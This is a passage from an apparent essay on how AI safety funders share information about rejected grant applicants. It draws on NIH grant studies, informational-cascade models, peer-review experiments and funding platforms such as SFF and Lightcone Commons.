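Government science funding offers a much larger sample, and one that includes failed applications. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for its standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. The grants were worth about $1.7 million each.

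Reviewers score every application, and each NIH institute funds applications roughly in order of score until its money runs out. Applicants just above and just below that cutoff are almost equally good, so a later difference between them should come mainly from the grant. This comparison is called a regression-discontinuity design. Institutes sometimes skip an application above the cutoff or fund one below it, so Jacob and Lefgren compared applicants by which side of the cutoff they fell on, then estimated the effect of a grant by adjusting for the difference in how often the two groups were funded.

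Winning an NIH grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, so the typical applicant near the funding cutoff would have published around 14 papers without it. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that scientists who lose move to another source of money. If so, the study understates the effect of research funding, because it compares people who had an NIH grant with people who mostly had another grant.

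*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH fellowship for early-career scientists, argues that regression discontinuity doesn't fit many science-funding systems because staff use their own judgement in choosing whom to fund. If staff pick the more promising applicants near the funding line, a simple comparison of winners with losers will make grants look more useful than they are. Comparing applicants on the two sides of the line reduces this problem, and any remaining bias would make the effect look larger, so it wouldn't explain an effect as small as 7 percent.

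The result is good evidence that losing one grant seldom stops an established scientist. Most NIH applicants have a university post, a laboratory and colleagues with grants, and those who lose can revise the proposal and resubmit it to the NIH. Two independent AI safety researchers have none of these advantages, and a refusal could easily lead them to change careers. The rejected applicants near the funding line had also impressed their reviewers almost enough to win, so the study provides little evidence about projects that reviewers thought were failing.

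Jacob and Lefgren counted each scientist's papers regardless of topic. Their data therefore don't distinguish a scientist who dropped a rejected idea and found money for a better one from a scientist who took the rejected idea to another funder and worked on it for five more years.

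## What do funders tell each other about the applicants they reject?

Funders share applications far more readily than they share their opinions of them. Two grantmakers may discuss an applicant in private, but most of the larger arrangements exist to help applicants find money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons can each refuse to handle a grant that a funder wants to make, but the funder can still pay for the project another way.

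| Arrangement | Who sees the application | Who may hear a low opinion of it | What the applicant knows | Can it stop a grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private enquiry | the funders who received it | the funder who asks | often nothing | no |
| Nonlinear's emergency fund | about 30 donors | donors in its group chat | agreed to the sharing | no |
| Nonlinear Network | about 50 funders | funders who discuss it | asked for the sharing | no |
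| SFF main round, 2026 | recommenders, funders, staff | the same people | sometimes gets comments | yes, within SFF |
| Lightcone Commons | funders, evaluators, direct grantors | usually funders and evaluators | who can read it, but not what they wrote | only if the platform is sending the money |
| grantmaking.ai round, 2026 | anyone | anyone | whatever the site publishes | no |

### Asking in private

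The simplest method is for one grantmaker to write to another. A commenter in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* pointed out that funders could already do this in 2023 if they suspected that someone had turned a project down. Only the two grantmakers learn the answer, and the applicant may never know they talked. Some donors backed projects because they expected the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to approve them, when it had already rejected them. One such message would have corrected that mistake.

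A funder can easily ask other funders about one large grant, but doing so for hundreds of small ones is impractical. BlueDot's 1,276 grants average about $7,000. Asking the other five open funders about each would have taken 6,380 enquiries, counting only the projects BlueDot was about to fund.

Private messages can also help a rejected applicant. Scott Alexander, who runs the ACX grant programme, sometimes sent projects he didn't fund to foundations or investors he thought would suit them better, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024). He usually turned projects down because he had run out of money, and he passed on several AI alignment proposals that he couldn't fully evaluate. A funder who knew this would hardly count his rejection against an applicant.

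Private enquiries between funders can't stop a project, because a funder can still support it despite any objections, or avoid hearing them by not asking.

### What to pass on

The LTFF grantmaker who described about ten rejections in 2023 also listed what funders should and shouldn't tell each other informally. A commenter in the same discussion gave a different list.

| Information | LTFF grantmaker | Commenter |
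|---|---|---|
| The proposal fell short of the funder's bar | keep private | keep private |
| Problems with the applicant's character | share the findings if there is consent, otherwise only the funder's own judgement | share if reasonably well verified |
| Poor work on an earlier grant, with private results | share | share if the funder evaluated it directly |
| Poor work on an earlier grant, with public results | keep private, especially if the next funder knows the field | share if the funder evaluated it directly |
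| A low opinion from someone in a related field | share if the next funder doesn't know the field | keep private |
| Something the applicant said in confidence | keep private | not covered |

The grantmaker's list mostly follows the idea that a funder should pass on what the next funder couldn't find out alone, and let it judge everything else. If only the LTFF has read an unpublished report, nobody else can say whether the report was any good. But if an applicant told one funder in confidence that they had abandoned a project because of a family tragedy, that funder should keep this private. The grantmaker also wanted funders to tell each other about earlier grants to the same person, unless they had promised not to, because even public grants are easy to miss.

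The two disagreed most about experts. The commenter thought that each funder should find its own experts. The grantmaker doubted that other funders would have the time or the investigative skill, and gave two invented examples of what a funder could miss. In one, an applicant describes a new approach to asteroid risks, and an adviser says it is standard in astrophysics. In the other, an applicant has published in a field's top journals, but people in the field know that those journals are easy to get into and that the best work appears elsewhere. The grantmaker wouldn't have been too surprised to learn that some of their own past grants had involved mistakes like these.

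The grantmaker's rule seems better here, as long as funders pass on the expert's reasons as well as the verdict. The next funder can check whether an asteroid method is standard, but not a bare report that an expert was unimpressed. If the expert was wrong, the mistake could spread to every funder who hears the verdict.

Neither would disclose an ordinary rejection, but this withholds little information when the funder accepts few projects. In the running example, the funder accepts 18 projects in 100, and a rejection lowers the chance that a project is strong from 20 percent to 12. If the funder accepted 6 in 100, a rejection would lower the chance only to just under 18 percent, because the funder would also reject most of the strong projects.

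If funders report only serious problems, others can easily read too much into silence. Suppose one applicant in 20 has a serious hidden problem, and a funder that investigates such an applicant finds the problem 60 percent of the time. If the funder investigated every applicant and has nothing to report about this one, the chance of a problem falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent. But if it investigated only a third of them, chosen at random, and rejected the rest after reading the proposal, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. A funder making a private enquiry should therefore ask whether the other funder investigated the applicant at all.

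### What rejected applicants hear

The LTFF mostly didn't give its reasons in this kind of detail, even to the applicants. The grantmaker was a little sad about this but thought it probably right, mainly because the fund had too few people. With about three times the capacity, the grantmaker would have liked to give more feedback. Until then, it was more important to decide faster, have more people read each application, and communicate better with donors and the public. Feedback for the most promising applicants also came before feedback for the rest. The grantmaker had once written an applicant a long explanation, but was persuaded not to send it, "in retrospect for probably the right reasons".

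One reader said they might not be comfortable with grantmakers telling each other things they weren't willing to tell the applicant. This objection is strong when the information concerns someone's character. Applicants can't correct a false rumour they don't know about, and it may keep getting them rejected without explanation.

The grantmaker suggested a chat channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. About 97 percent of the time, the grantmaker would be happy for the applicant and everyone else to see the fund's thoughts. The channel would therefore work well for ordinary rejections, such as a plan that seemed too expensive for its likely results, but badly for the other 3 percent, which probably includes many of the cases other funders most need to know about.

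### One application for fifty funders

When FTX collapsed, Nonlinear set up an emergency fund to support people until larger funders could step in, and asked other donors to help. It put the applications of everyone who consented into a database that about 30 donors could read, and opened a group chat where the donors could work together. Some donors investigated applicants and made their own decisions, while others, including Alexander, preferred to follow Nonlinear's recommendations. Together the donors gave roughly $500,000.

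Nonlinear estimated that sharing the applications had possibly led to four times as many people getting funding and ten times as much money being given. Nobody can observe what the donors would have done without the database, but a large effect is plausible because many of them had probably never heard of most of the applicants.

The Nonlinear Network followed in 2023. Applicants could paste in a proposal they had written for another funder, even if that funder was still deciding. They could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to a few million. The 50 or so funders in the network would get a database of applications that matched their interests, such as interpretability or forecasting, and could write directly to anyone they wanted to fund.

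Nonlinear said one advantage was that funders wouldn't have to reject anyone directly, because they could simply not reply to projects they disliked. But a funder who opened the database a month later wouldn't be able to tell whether 40 others had read a proposal and passed or nobody had looked at it.

Woods planned to add channels where funders could discuss applicants. She thought this might make a lone optimist less likely to fund a harmful project, because that funder would see the others' doubts. Nonlinear also expected that if someone funded a bad idea, people on the Effective Altruism Forum would criticize it harshly. A commenter doubted that anyone there would notice small projects, and worried that many poor ones could together do harm.

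A reader of the announcement raised two other problems. Fifty funders might all spend time on the same application when grantmakers' time was already scarce. Each might also expect another funder to pay, and so save its money for people who had applied only to it. In that case, applying to more funders could make a good project less likely to get money.

### Three ways to warn other funders

Grantmakers have good reasons not to write about rejected applicants in discussion channels. One commenter in the 2023 thread explained that a grantmaker usually stops investigating once a project clearly falls below the bar, without needing to know whether it is slightly useful, useless or harmful. To warn others, the grantmaker would have to investigate the rejected project further and write a case strong enough to persuade them. The warning might also reach the applicant. Another commenter said that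 a person who gives negative feedback gains nothing and may make an enemy.

Commenters suggested three ways around this. One was a query service run by a trusted third party who would know about every rejected proposal. When a cautious funder asked about a project, the third party would put them in touch with the funders who had rejected it. The commenter who suggested this feared that a public database would show every risky proposal to entrepreneurs who worry little about doing harm. But those entrepreneurs would also be the least likely to use the query service. The commenter admitted that the system was complicated, too.

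Another idea was a screening panel of three people chosen at random. If all three thought a project would probably do harm, the network wouldn't send it to funders. A split vote could go to a second panel. The commenter accepted that the panel would sometimes block a good project, and that the idea depends on reviewers being well informed and wanting the same things. The panel would also add three readings per application before any funder saw it. Blocked applicants could still write to funders directly.

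The same commenter's alternative was to let each funder who read an application rate it anonymously as beneficial, harmful or neither. Other funders would see the totals, and the network would remove a project if the ratings suggested that most of the group would call it harmful. This takes little time and doesn't identify the raters. But the one funder who likes a project might read it before most of the others have rated it. The ratings also come without reasons, so "harmful" could mean that a funder found faked data or disliked the topic.

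The table estimates how well each idea would work for the project worth −$200,000 from the previous section, assuming 50 independent funders and the same errors in judgement as before.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one funder backs the project |
|---|---|
| No shared warnings | 68% |
| Query service, if half the funders ask and heed the warning | 44% |
| Anonymous ratings, if a third of the funders who dislike it rate it | 18% |
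| Anonymous ratings, if all of them rate it | 7% |
| Panel of three reviewers who aren't funders | 5% |

The ratings rows assume that the network removes a project after three "harmful" ratings, and that a funder who likes the project pays immediately. The panel row leaves out second panels. A panel would block a project worth +$100,000 only about once in 250 times, so it looks like the best of these ideas if the reviewers judge independently. It would do worse if they shared a bias, and a large shared bias could make the panel block many good projects of the same kind.

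### The S-process at SFF

SFF's 2026 main round had twelve recommenders across a general track and two specialised tracks, for freedom and fairness. According to SFF (2026), recommenders in all three would evaluate every application with guaranteed eligibility. They could read one another's notes and ask questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) that the number of applications had put the process under a lot of strain and that nobody could keep track of more than 200 at once.

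Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much another dollar would be worth after the first $10,000, the first $100,000, and so on. The software then takes turns on the recommenders' behalf, each time giving money to the applicant for whom another dollar is worth most on that recommender's curves. The funders decide at the end how much money to assign to each recommender.

Suppose two recommenders think the pair's bug-spotting study is worthless, and a third ranks it first. The third recommender's share of the money pays for the study, and the two low scores don't reduce that funding. The S-process is therefore close to a polyarchy, except that the recommenders can argue beforehand. The two who dislike the study can try to persuade the third, or persuade the funders to give the third less money.

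These discussions change recommendations. The evaluator who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* noticed that a colleague's curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The evaluator disagreed, and the colleague raised some of the curves.

Part of the 2026 money may have been allocated under a different rule. Manifund reports that $10.4 million, about a sixth of the total, went through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". If this is an average of the recommenders' scores, as its name suggests, a low score would count against a project in that part of the round.

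Recommenders hear much less from people outside SFF. The same evaluator complained that they don't by default get the information professional grantmakers have about an organisation, that SFF can't really coordinate with other funders, and that it may not be set up to deal with adverse selection. Nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. This makes it easier for a rejected project to start afresh there, and means recommenders may not know when another funder would cover a project's whole cost, leaving SFF's money free for something else.

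### SFF's advisory panel

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, can decline to handle a grant that the recommenders want. It is most likely to do this when it thinks the risk of harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026, it asked nine outside organisations to form an Advisory Organizations Panel and give a view on 30 to 35 proposed grants, including some where people disagreed about the balance of good and harm. Each organisation could answer positive, negative or abstain, and add comments.

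SFC says it typically tells SFF's recommenders and Speculators how many positive and negative opinions a grant received (SFC, 2026). Only SFC's staff and the funders can see which organisation gave which opinion, so that the organisations can speak freely. SFC does not say that it shares these counts or the attributed opinions with applicants.

This is close to the anonymous ratings that the commenter suggested in 2023, but it covers only a selected group of grants. The panel only advises SFC, and no number of negative opinions automatically removes a grant. SFC at first told Speculators and recommenders that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. It now says this was a miscommunication caused by confusion inside the company.

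The panel's members know the field well, which also gives them conflicts of interest. SFC chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and some of them may compete with the applicants for money, staff or influence. Four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five have not, so applicants can't tell whether a rival was among them.

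SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not forwarded some of the grants they recommended. But SFC can stop only grants that go through SFF, and SFF's two funders also give through Lightcone Commons, where SFC has no say. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more chaos, because it thinks more grants would then carry serious risks.

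Even within SFF, a refusal can come after some of the money has been paid. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for one researcher, saying that his public statements were contrary to its values. Its funders wouldn't pay the rest, but an earlier Speculation Grant had already gone out. Every other funder could read the announcement, but it contained nothing about the quality of his research, so it gave a funder who didn't mind the statements no reason to think less of the project.

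### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons shares applications more widely than SFF does. By default, all funders, evaluators and direct grantors on the platform can read them. Its *Apply for funding* warns applicants that these people may also show an application to outsiders for advice, or say publicly that someone applied. Applicants with very sensitive information can leave it out and ask evaluators to contact them for it. The platform imported some applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and emailed the applicants so they could edit them.

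Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* promises would-be funders every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money. But they need to persuade Habryka that they will keep applicants' information confidential and are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000.

Evaluators can keep a written evaluation private or share it with named people, with all funders and evaluators, or with everyone on the platform except applicants. No setting shares it with the applicant. In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to see past comments about an organisation if the writer made them widely visible. If BlueDot and TAIF both evaluated projects on the platform, each could then see what the other had thought of the pair's study. Lundin is already an evaluator there, so at least half of that condition is already met.

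The cost-sharing rules address the worry that each funder will wait for the others to pay. Funders who want the same project split the bill in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. If two funders with $10 million and $5 million both want to fund the pair's $60,000 study, they pay $40,000 and $20,000. If the larger funder would support the study only up to $30,000, it pays $20,000 of that first $30,000 and the smaller funder pays $10,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $30,000 alone.

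The smaller funder learns from this that the larger one has doubts, and it has to pay twice as much if it still wants the whole study done. If the larger funder contributed nothing, the smaller one would have to pay three times as much. Disagreement therefore makes a project more expensive for its supporters, but $60,000 is only a little over 1 percent of the smaller funder's budget.

Funders can change their allocations until the round ends, and the others can respond to each change. The round closes only when every funder has approved its own final list. Funders then have two months to pay. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka will bar any funder that doesn't from later rounds. Funders can pay grantees directly or through the platform's nonprofit or company. Habryka may refuse to send a particular grant through the platform, but the funder can still pay it directly.

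However, one of the evaluators wrote in a November 2026 post, whose title also begins *Lightcone Commons*, that funders had vetoed some recommendations. This may only mean that they refused to spend their own money on those projects, which the rules allow. If it meant that one funder could block another's grant, it would contradict the launch post.

In the same account, about $5 million followed one evaluator's recommendations, even though, by a rough comparison, only one other evaluator's list agreed less with the main picks. People told the evaluator that the money had probably come because the list was so different. Funders who value unusual opinions will fund projects that most evaluators passed over, which helps both neglected projects and weak ones that most evaluators correctly ranked low.

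Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that funders send through them, or about $100,000 in this case. They earn nothing directly for warning others about a bad project, though careful warnings might persuade funders to trust them with more money later. This evaluator also found it hard to give low rankings to projects run by people they knew. Between 30 and 40 percent of the money had gone to people with whom the evaluator had a close relationship or another conflict of interest, and the evaluator reported all of these conflicts to the funders.

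Some organisations funded in the round asked to remain private, and the evaluator noted that the platform's published totals had left out hidden grants. A funder outside the platform could therefore wrongly conclude that nobody wanted to fund one of these organisations, when Lightcone Commons had just done so.

Direct grantors can act before this discussion takes place. A funder gives each of them a budget and decides how closely to check their grants. It can review each grant itself, have the platform's staff go through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately. If a direct grantor gives the pair $60,000 and the next round allocates $40,000 to their study, that $40,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor has $60,000 less to give, unless a funder replaces some of it.

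Direct grantors may also know less than the people who decide more slowly. By default, evaluators' rankings are visible to funders and other evaluators, and one of the settings for written evaluations excludes direct grantors. A grantor could therefore fund a project without seeing that several evaluators had ranked it near the bottom or reading their reasons.

The Epistemics Fund, which the research organisation Ought sponsors, accepts applications through the Lightcone Commons platform. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, these applications also enter the platform's standard round. If the Epistemics Fund rejects a project, other funders can therefore already read its proposal.

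### Reviewing in public

grantmaking.ai went furthest towards openness. Its organisers planned to make every application, review and decision in their $1 million round public, so that other funders could use the results. They also built profiles where organisations could say how much money they had left and which funders they were waiting to hear from. Reviewers would publish their favourite projects with explanations, and anyone could comment.

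Of the 581 applications, screeners removed 143 and reviewers endorsed 91. The other 347 passed screening but were not endorsed. The 33 grants averaged about $30,000. Another funder could usefully start with the endorsed projects that got no money.

The results are less helpful about the 347 projects. Some may have struck every reviewer as weak, while others may have appealed to nobody or received little attention. People are also reluctant to criticise applicants publicly, for the reasons commenters gave in 2023, so a public site will tend to collect more praise than warnings. Anyone who disagreed with the reviewers could still fund any of the 548 projects that received nothing.

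Public review is least suited to allegations of dishonesty or abuse, because a false one can ruin an innocent person. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wanted the field to have one or more ways to report problems. Young didn't know how to avoid a chilling effect but thought it was bad to have none. Austin Chen replied that there should be an "AI safety court" that hears disputes and publishes its verdicts and reasons, with much less trouble and expense than an ordinary court.

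Chen mainly had in mind community spaces, events and admissions, but funders could use the rulings too. Such a court couldn't stop a funder from paying for a project, but after giving an applicant accused of faking data a chance to respond, it could tell all funders at once if the charge was true, including those who would never have thought to ask.

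## When does knowing of earlier rejections make decisions worse?

A funder that knows about earlier rejections usually decides better than one that doesn't. It can decide worse if it knows only the verdicts, because a few early verdicts can outweigh whatever later funders conclude from reading the proposal. Knowing about rejections can also affect how funders read a proposal and who applies.

### How two rejections can settle the matter

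Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that people who sensibly learn from earlier decisions can end up copying them instead of using their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade, and their first example is a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who hears that another journal rejected the paper should lean towards rejecting it too, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further. Only rejections can cascade, because one acceptance ends the search, and the same is true of a project looking for a funder.

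Suppose that in the running example a strong project gains twice as much as a weak one loses, so a project is worth funding if its chance of being strong is above one in three. The pair's bug-spotting study is strong, but the first funder misjudges it and rejects it. The second funder knows about the rejection. If it liked the study, it would still put the chance at 41 percent and fund it, so when it refuses, everyone can tell that it disliked the study too. The third funder likes the study, but after two rejections it puts the chance at only 28 percent, so it also refuses.

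The fourth funder can work out that the third would have refused whatever it thought of the study, so it learns nothing from the third refusal. It likes the study too, but it also arrives at 28 percent and refuses. Even if fifty more funders liked the study, none would pay for it. This happens to a quarter of strong projects, because each of the first two funders rejects half of them.

In a model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people choose in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. If each person's private evidence is right 75 percent of the time, the group still settles on the wrong choice about 19 percent of the time. This is true even with 1,000 people, whose combined evidence is far more than they need to choose correctly.

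Knowing of earlier rejections can make decisions worse if the best judge goes first. If the first funder's evidence is slightly better than everyone else's, the second funder follows the first, and later funders learn nothing new. An applicant therefore risks more by starting with the most respected funder than by starting elsewhere, if the others will hear the result.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

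### Sharing reasons instead of verdicts

The table compares three versions of the example. Each of the 100 projects goes to up to ten funders, one at a time, until one funds it. A strong project gains $80,000 and a weak one loses $40,000.

| What a later funder knows | Strong projects funded | Weak projects funded | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier funders | 20 | 52 | −$0.5 million |
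| Only that they refused | 15 | 15 | +$0.6 million |
| What each of them thought of the proposal | 19 | 20 | +$0.8 million |

Knowing only the verdicts is still much better than knowing nothing, because it stops most of the weak projects. But the funders do better still if each one passes on the opinion it formed of the proposal before taking the others into account. The third funder would then record that it liked the study, even though it refused to pay for it. When the fourth also likes it, there are two favourable opinions and two unfavourable ones, so the study has a 66 percent chance of being strong and the fourth funder pays for it.

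Written reasons can help more than this. If TAIF wrote that it turned the pair down because they had no access to a suitable model, and they now have access, BlueDot can ignore that rejection. It couldn't do this if it knew only that TAIF had said no.

Funders who see only verdicts can also give repeated rejections too much weight. Suppose eight funders have refused the study, the last six only because of the first two. A specialist then reads it, and her approval is strong enough to multiply the odds that the study is good by 20. She should count only the first two rejections, which puts the chance that it is good at 61 percent, but if she counts all eight, she gets 4 percent. A funder that tells others about its rejection should therefore say whether it already knew about earlier ones.

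A cascade starts from little evidence, so a small amount of new evidence can break it. In the 1,000-person example, publishing one extra piece of evidence on average raises the chance of ending up with the right choice from 81 to 86 percent, and publishing ten raises it to 98 percent. For the pair, early results from a BlueDot Rapid Grant might provide that evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues note that actions may be more credible than words, which is a reason to trust funders' decisions over their stated opinions. This argument is good for grants, because the funder has backed its opinion with money, but weaker for rejections, which cost the funder almost nothing.

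### An experiment with a rejection label

The model assumes that people assess a proposal accurately before they allow for what others decided. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether knowing about a rejection changes the scores reviewers give. The reviewers were mostly master's and PhD students at five leading US universities, and each received one of 19 machine-learning papers that no journal or conference had yet accepted. They were competing for places as reviewers at ICML, a major conference, and did not know that the exercise was also an experiment.

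Every paper had a short checklist on its first page. For a random half of the students, the checklist included a line saying that NeurIPS, a similar conference, had rejected the paper. The other half read the same papers without that line. The analysis covers 133 reviews.

Students who saw the line gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). When one student from each group read the same paper, the one who saw the line gave the higher score 42 percent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with the 50 percent expected if the line had no effect. The students' confidence in their scores didn't change.

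Each paper in the study had only about seven reviewers, and experienced reviewers might react differently. The students didn't see the earlier reviews or the authors' explanation of what had changed since. They also reviewed finished papers, while a funder has to guess how future work will turn out.

A lower score isn't necessarily a mistake, either, as Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, the 42 percent corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. In the running example, with bell-shaped errors, a funder that hears of one rejection should raise its bar by about 0.46 standard deviations, so by that standard the students underreacted.

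Past rejections do carry some information about papers. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected papers that later appeared in a journal of similar standing received about 16 percent fewer citations than the median for papers in that journal that had never been rejected. The gap was about 22 percent for papers that moved to a higher-ranked journal.

The clarity scores are harder to defend. Students who saw the line rated the same text 0.44 points lower for clarity on a five-point scale. Readers can judge for themselves whether a paper is clear, so a past rejection should hardly affect that score. The drop suggests that the line changed how some students read the paper. A funder counts a rejection twice if it rates a plan as less clear because others refused it, then lowers its overall estimate for the same reason.

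### Several rejections, one source

Double counting is also likely when funders rely on the same informant. Suppose three funders each ask the same former colleague about an applicant, hear that he is difficult to work with, and reject him. A fourth funder likes the project but sees the three rejections. If it treats them as independent, it will estimate an 18 percent chance that the project is strong, but it should estimate 41 percent if it knows that all three rest on one opinion.

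Funders can prevent this without naming an informant. They could say when a decision rested mainly on one reference, and a third party could check whether they had all relied on the same person.

Applicants may also give funders' opinions too much weight. In 2025, someone who had worked at charities inside and outside the effective altruism movement described an organisation that changed its strategy after a funder gave it perhaps three sentences of feedback, which it hadn't discussed with the funder or anyone else. On two other occasions, leaders of organisations had said that they moved heavily towards a funder's view without fully understanding the argument for it.

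The writer had low confidence in the account and drew many of the examples from animal welfare, so the account is only indirect evidence about AI safety. One commenter, who ran an organisation funded mostly from outside the movement, found the stories bizarre and could hardly think of a time when they would defer to a funder. Another thought organisations follow the largest funder mainly because they depend on its money.

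Either way, an applicant who rewrites a project to suit one funder makes the next funder's judgement less independent. If TAIF tells the pair that their study should cover more models, and they change it, BlueDot never sees the original version, which it might have preferred.

### Charges the applicant never sees

Giving applicants a chance to reply can prevent many wrongful rejections. Suppose that five applicants in 100 have done something seriously wrong, and that funders hear about three of them. Funders also hear false charges against two of the other 95. A funder that acts on all five charges rejects two innocent applicants. If three-quarters of falsely accused applicants could disprove the charge when asked, false charges would make up about 14 percent of those that remain, down from 40 percent.

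The NIH lets applicants respond to criticism of their proposals. It sends them the reviewers' scores and comments, and those who resubmit must address the comments (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2021, *Grant Review Feedback*). This works well for a complaint about an experiment, but a former employee's report of harassment is harder to share because the details may show who complained.

Keeping such reports quiet can also leave funders unaware of serious misconduct. According to the same 2025 account, staff at many animal welfare organisations knew of pervasive sexual harassment by certain people for several years before major funders heard about it. A reasonable compromise is for the funder to tell the applicant the charge, but not who made it, before passing it to other funders. If even that would endanger someone, the funder could share only its decision and say that the applicant hasn't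 had a chance to reply.

### Who stops applying

If rejections become known, applicants will be more careful about where they apply. Suppose the pair can approach two ordinary funders, each with a 50 percent chance of saying yes, and a third with unusual tastes and a 10 percent chance. If rejections stay private, trying all three gives the pair a 78 percent chance of a grant. But if two known rejections end the search, as in the cascade, their chance is 75 percent if they try the ordinary funders first and 55 percent if they start with the unusual one. They should avoid the unusual funder, so a funder that wants strange ideas will see fewer of them.

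Stelmakh and colleagues point out that authors who expect a rejection to follow them may hold a paper back until they have improved it, which saves reviewers' time. They also report that when ICFP, a conference on functional programming, let authors upload earlier reviews, nobody did, and the conference dropped the option. Presumably, those submitting papers didn't expect old reviews to help.

Some AI safety applicants already stop early. In 2023 Nonlinear reported that many knew of only one or two funders, that some thought it was "LTFF or bust", and that many gave up before they started. Applicants who already treat one rejection as the judgment of the whole field would have even more reason to quit if other funders treated it that way too.

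Newcomers can have this problem before anyone has rejected them, because funders ask them why nobody else has paid. If every funder waits for another to go first, a strong new project can go unfunded even though nobody dislikes it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments that found a similar problem for job seekers, in which employers took a long spell of unemployment as a sign that other employers had rejected the person.

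### What lenders choose to share

Lenders have long used credit registers, which record how borrowers have behaved with other lenders. In *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993), Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli found that lenders have more reason to share information when borrowers move often, because each lender then sees more applicants it doesn't know, and less when they fear competition. Sharing can also increase lending if safe borrowers were staying out of the market because lenders couldn't distinguish them from risky ones.

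Lenders can share too much about borrowers, according to Padilla and Pagano's *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000). When lenders tell each other only about defaults, borrowers try harder to repay, because a default would make every other lender think they were a bad risk. If lenders share everything they know about a borrower's quality, this incentive can weaken, because a single default or repayment then does less to change what other lenders think of the borrower.

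For AI safety, this supports sharing what grantees did with earlier money, such as whether they delivered the work or explained why they couldn't. People can improve that record by doing better. Sharing general opinions about their talent gives them less reason to try, and an ordinary rejection isn't evidence of how they handled a grant.

How long a record lasts also matters. US credit bureaus must remove most unpaid debts from credit reports after seven years. Someone who handled one grant badly at 23 has less reason to do better at 30 if the record never expires, but a record that disappears within months deters nobody. A rejection should expire sooner than a record of faked data, because the rejected plan may no longer exist.

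### Score first, then look

The obvious remedy is for each funder to score the proposal before learning what others thought. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested something close to this in two medical research competitions, where 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals. Most of the evaluators then saw invented scores presented as other reviewers' and could change their own.

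Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points on eight- or nine-point scales, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, both compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own. Lane and colleagues conclude that negative information influences evaluators more than positive information, which would favour safe projects over ambitious ones.

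Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that a score near the top of a scale has little room to rise. Among scores in the middle of the scale, which had room to move either way, the changes were almost equal, at 0.62 down and 0.56 up. But when Lane and colleagues compared each evaluator's own reviews within that group, the changes were 0.91 down and 0.51 up, so the question remains open.

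It is clearer that evaluators moved towards scores that were invented and so contained no information. One evaluator lowered a proposal's score from 5 to 3 after seeing scores of 1 to 3, explaining that the applicants hadn't dealt with a factor that could distort their results. That weakness may well have been real, but the evaluator took two points off for it only after seeing the invented scores.

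Scoring first therefore doesn't protect the final score, but it does preserve an independent first score, and funders should share that score rather than the final one. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, gives another reason to prefer first scores. In the first of the two competitions, reviewers changed their scores 47 percent of the time, but very highly cited scientists did so 24 percent less often than others. Revised scores therefore give highly cited reviewers extra influence. The organisers based the actual awards on the first scores alone.

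Discussion may not add much either. Boudreau describes a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same 65 grant proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores differed by at least two points out of six for 26 percent of proposals. Averaging the reviewers' first scores would have cut that to 14 percent. Some of that improvement arises because averages produce fewer extreme scores, but discussion did no better than averaging on a standard measure of agreement.

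Independent first reviews may also keep the first person to speak from having too much influence. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) compared two ways of running discussions among ICML reviewers who had already written their own reviews. Under both, scores moved towards the average of the first reviews, and acceptance rates didn't differ significantly.

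None of these experiments compared scoring grant proposals before learning of a rejection with scoring the same proposals afterwards. They also used panels that made one decision together, whereas each AI safety funder can fund a project alone. This difference matters because funders who never look at one another's opinions lose half a million dollars, as the first row of the table above shows. A funder should therefore read the proposal without knowing the others' views, but learn them before paying.

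On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator would submit a ranking of the pair's study before seeing the others' rankings. The platform could then show the original rankings with the reasons for them, and keep them visible if anyone changed their mind. Hiding the rankings wouldn't undo the influence of what an evaluator had already heard from a friend at TAIF, so evaluators would need to declare that too. Funders should still see well-supported evidence of faked data or abuse before they start reviewing the proposal.

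## Should applicants have to disclose earlier rejections?

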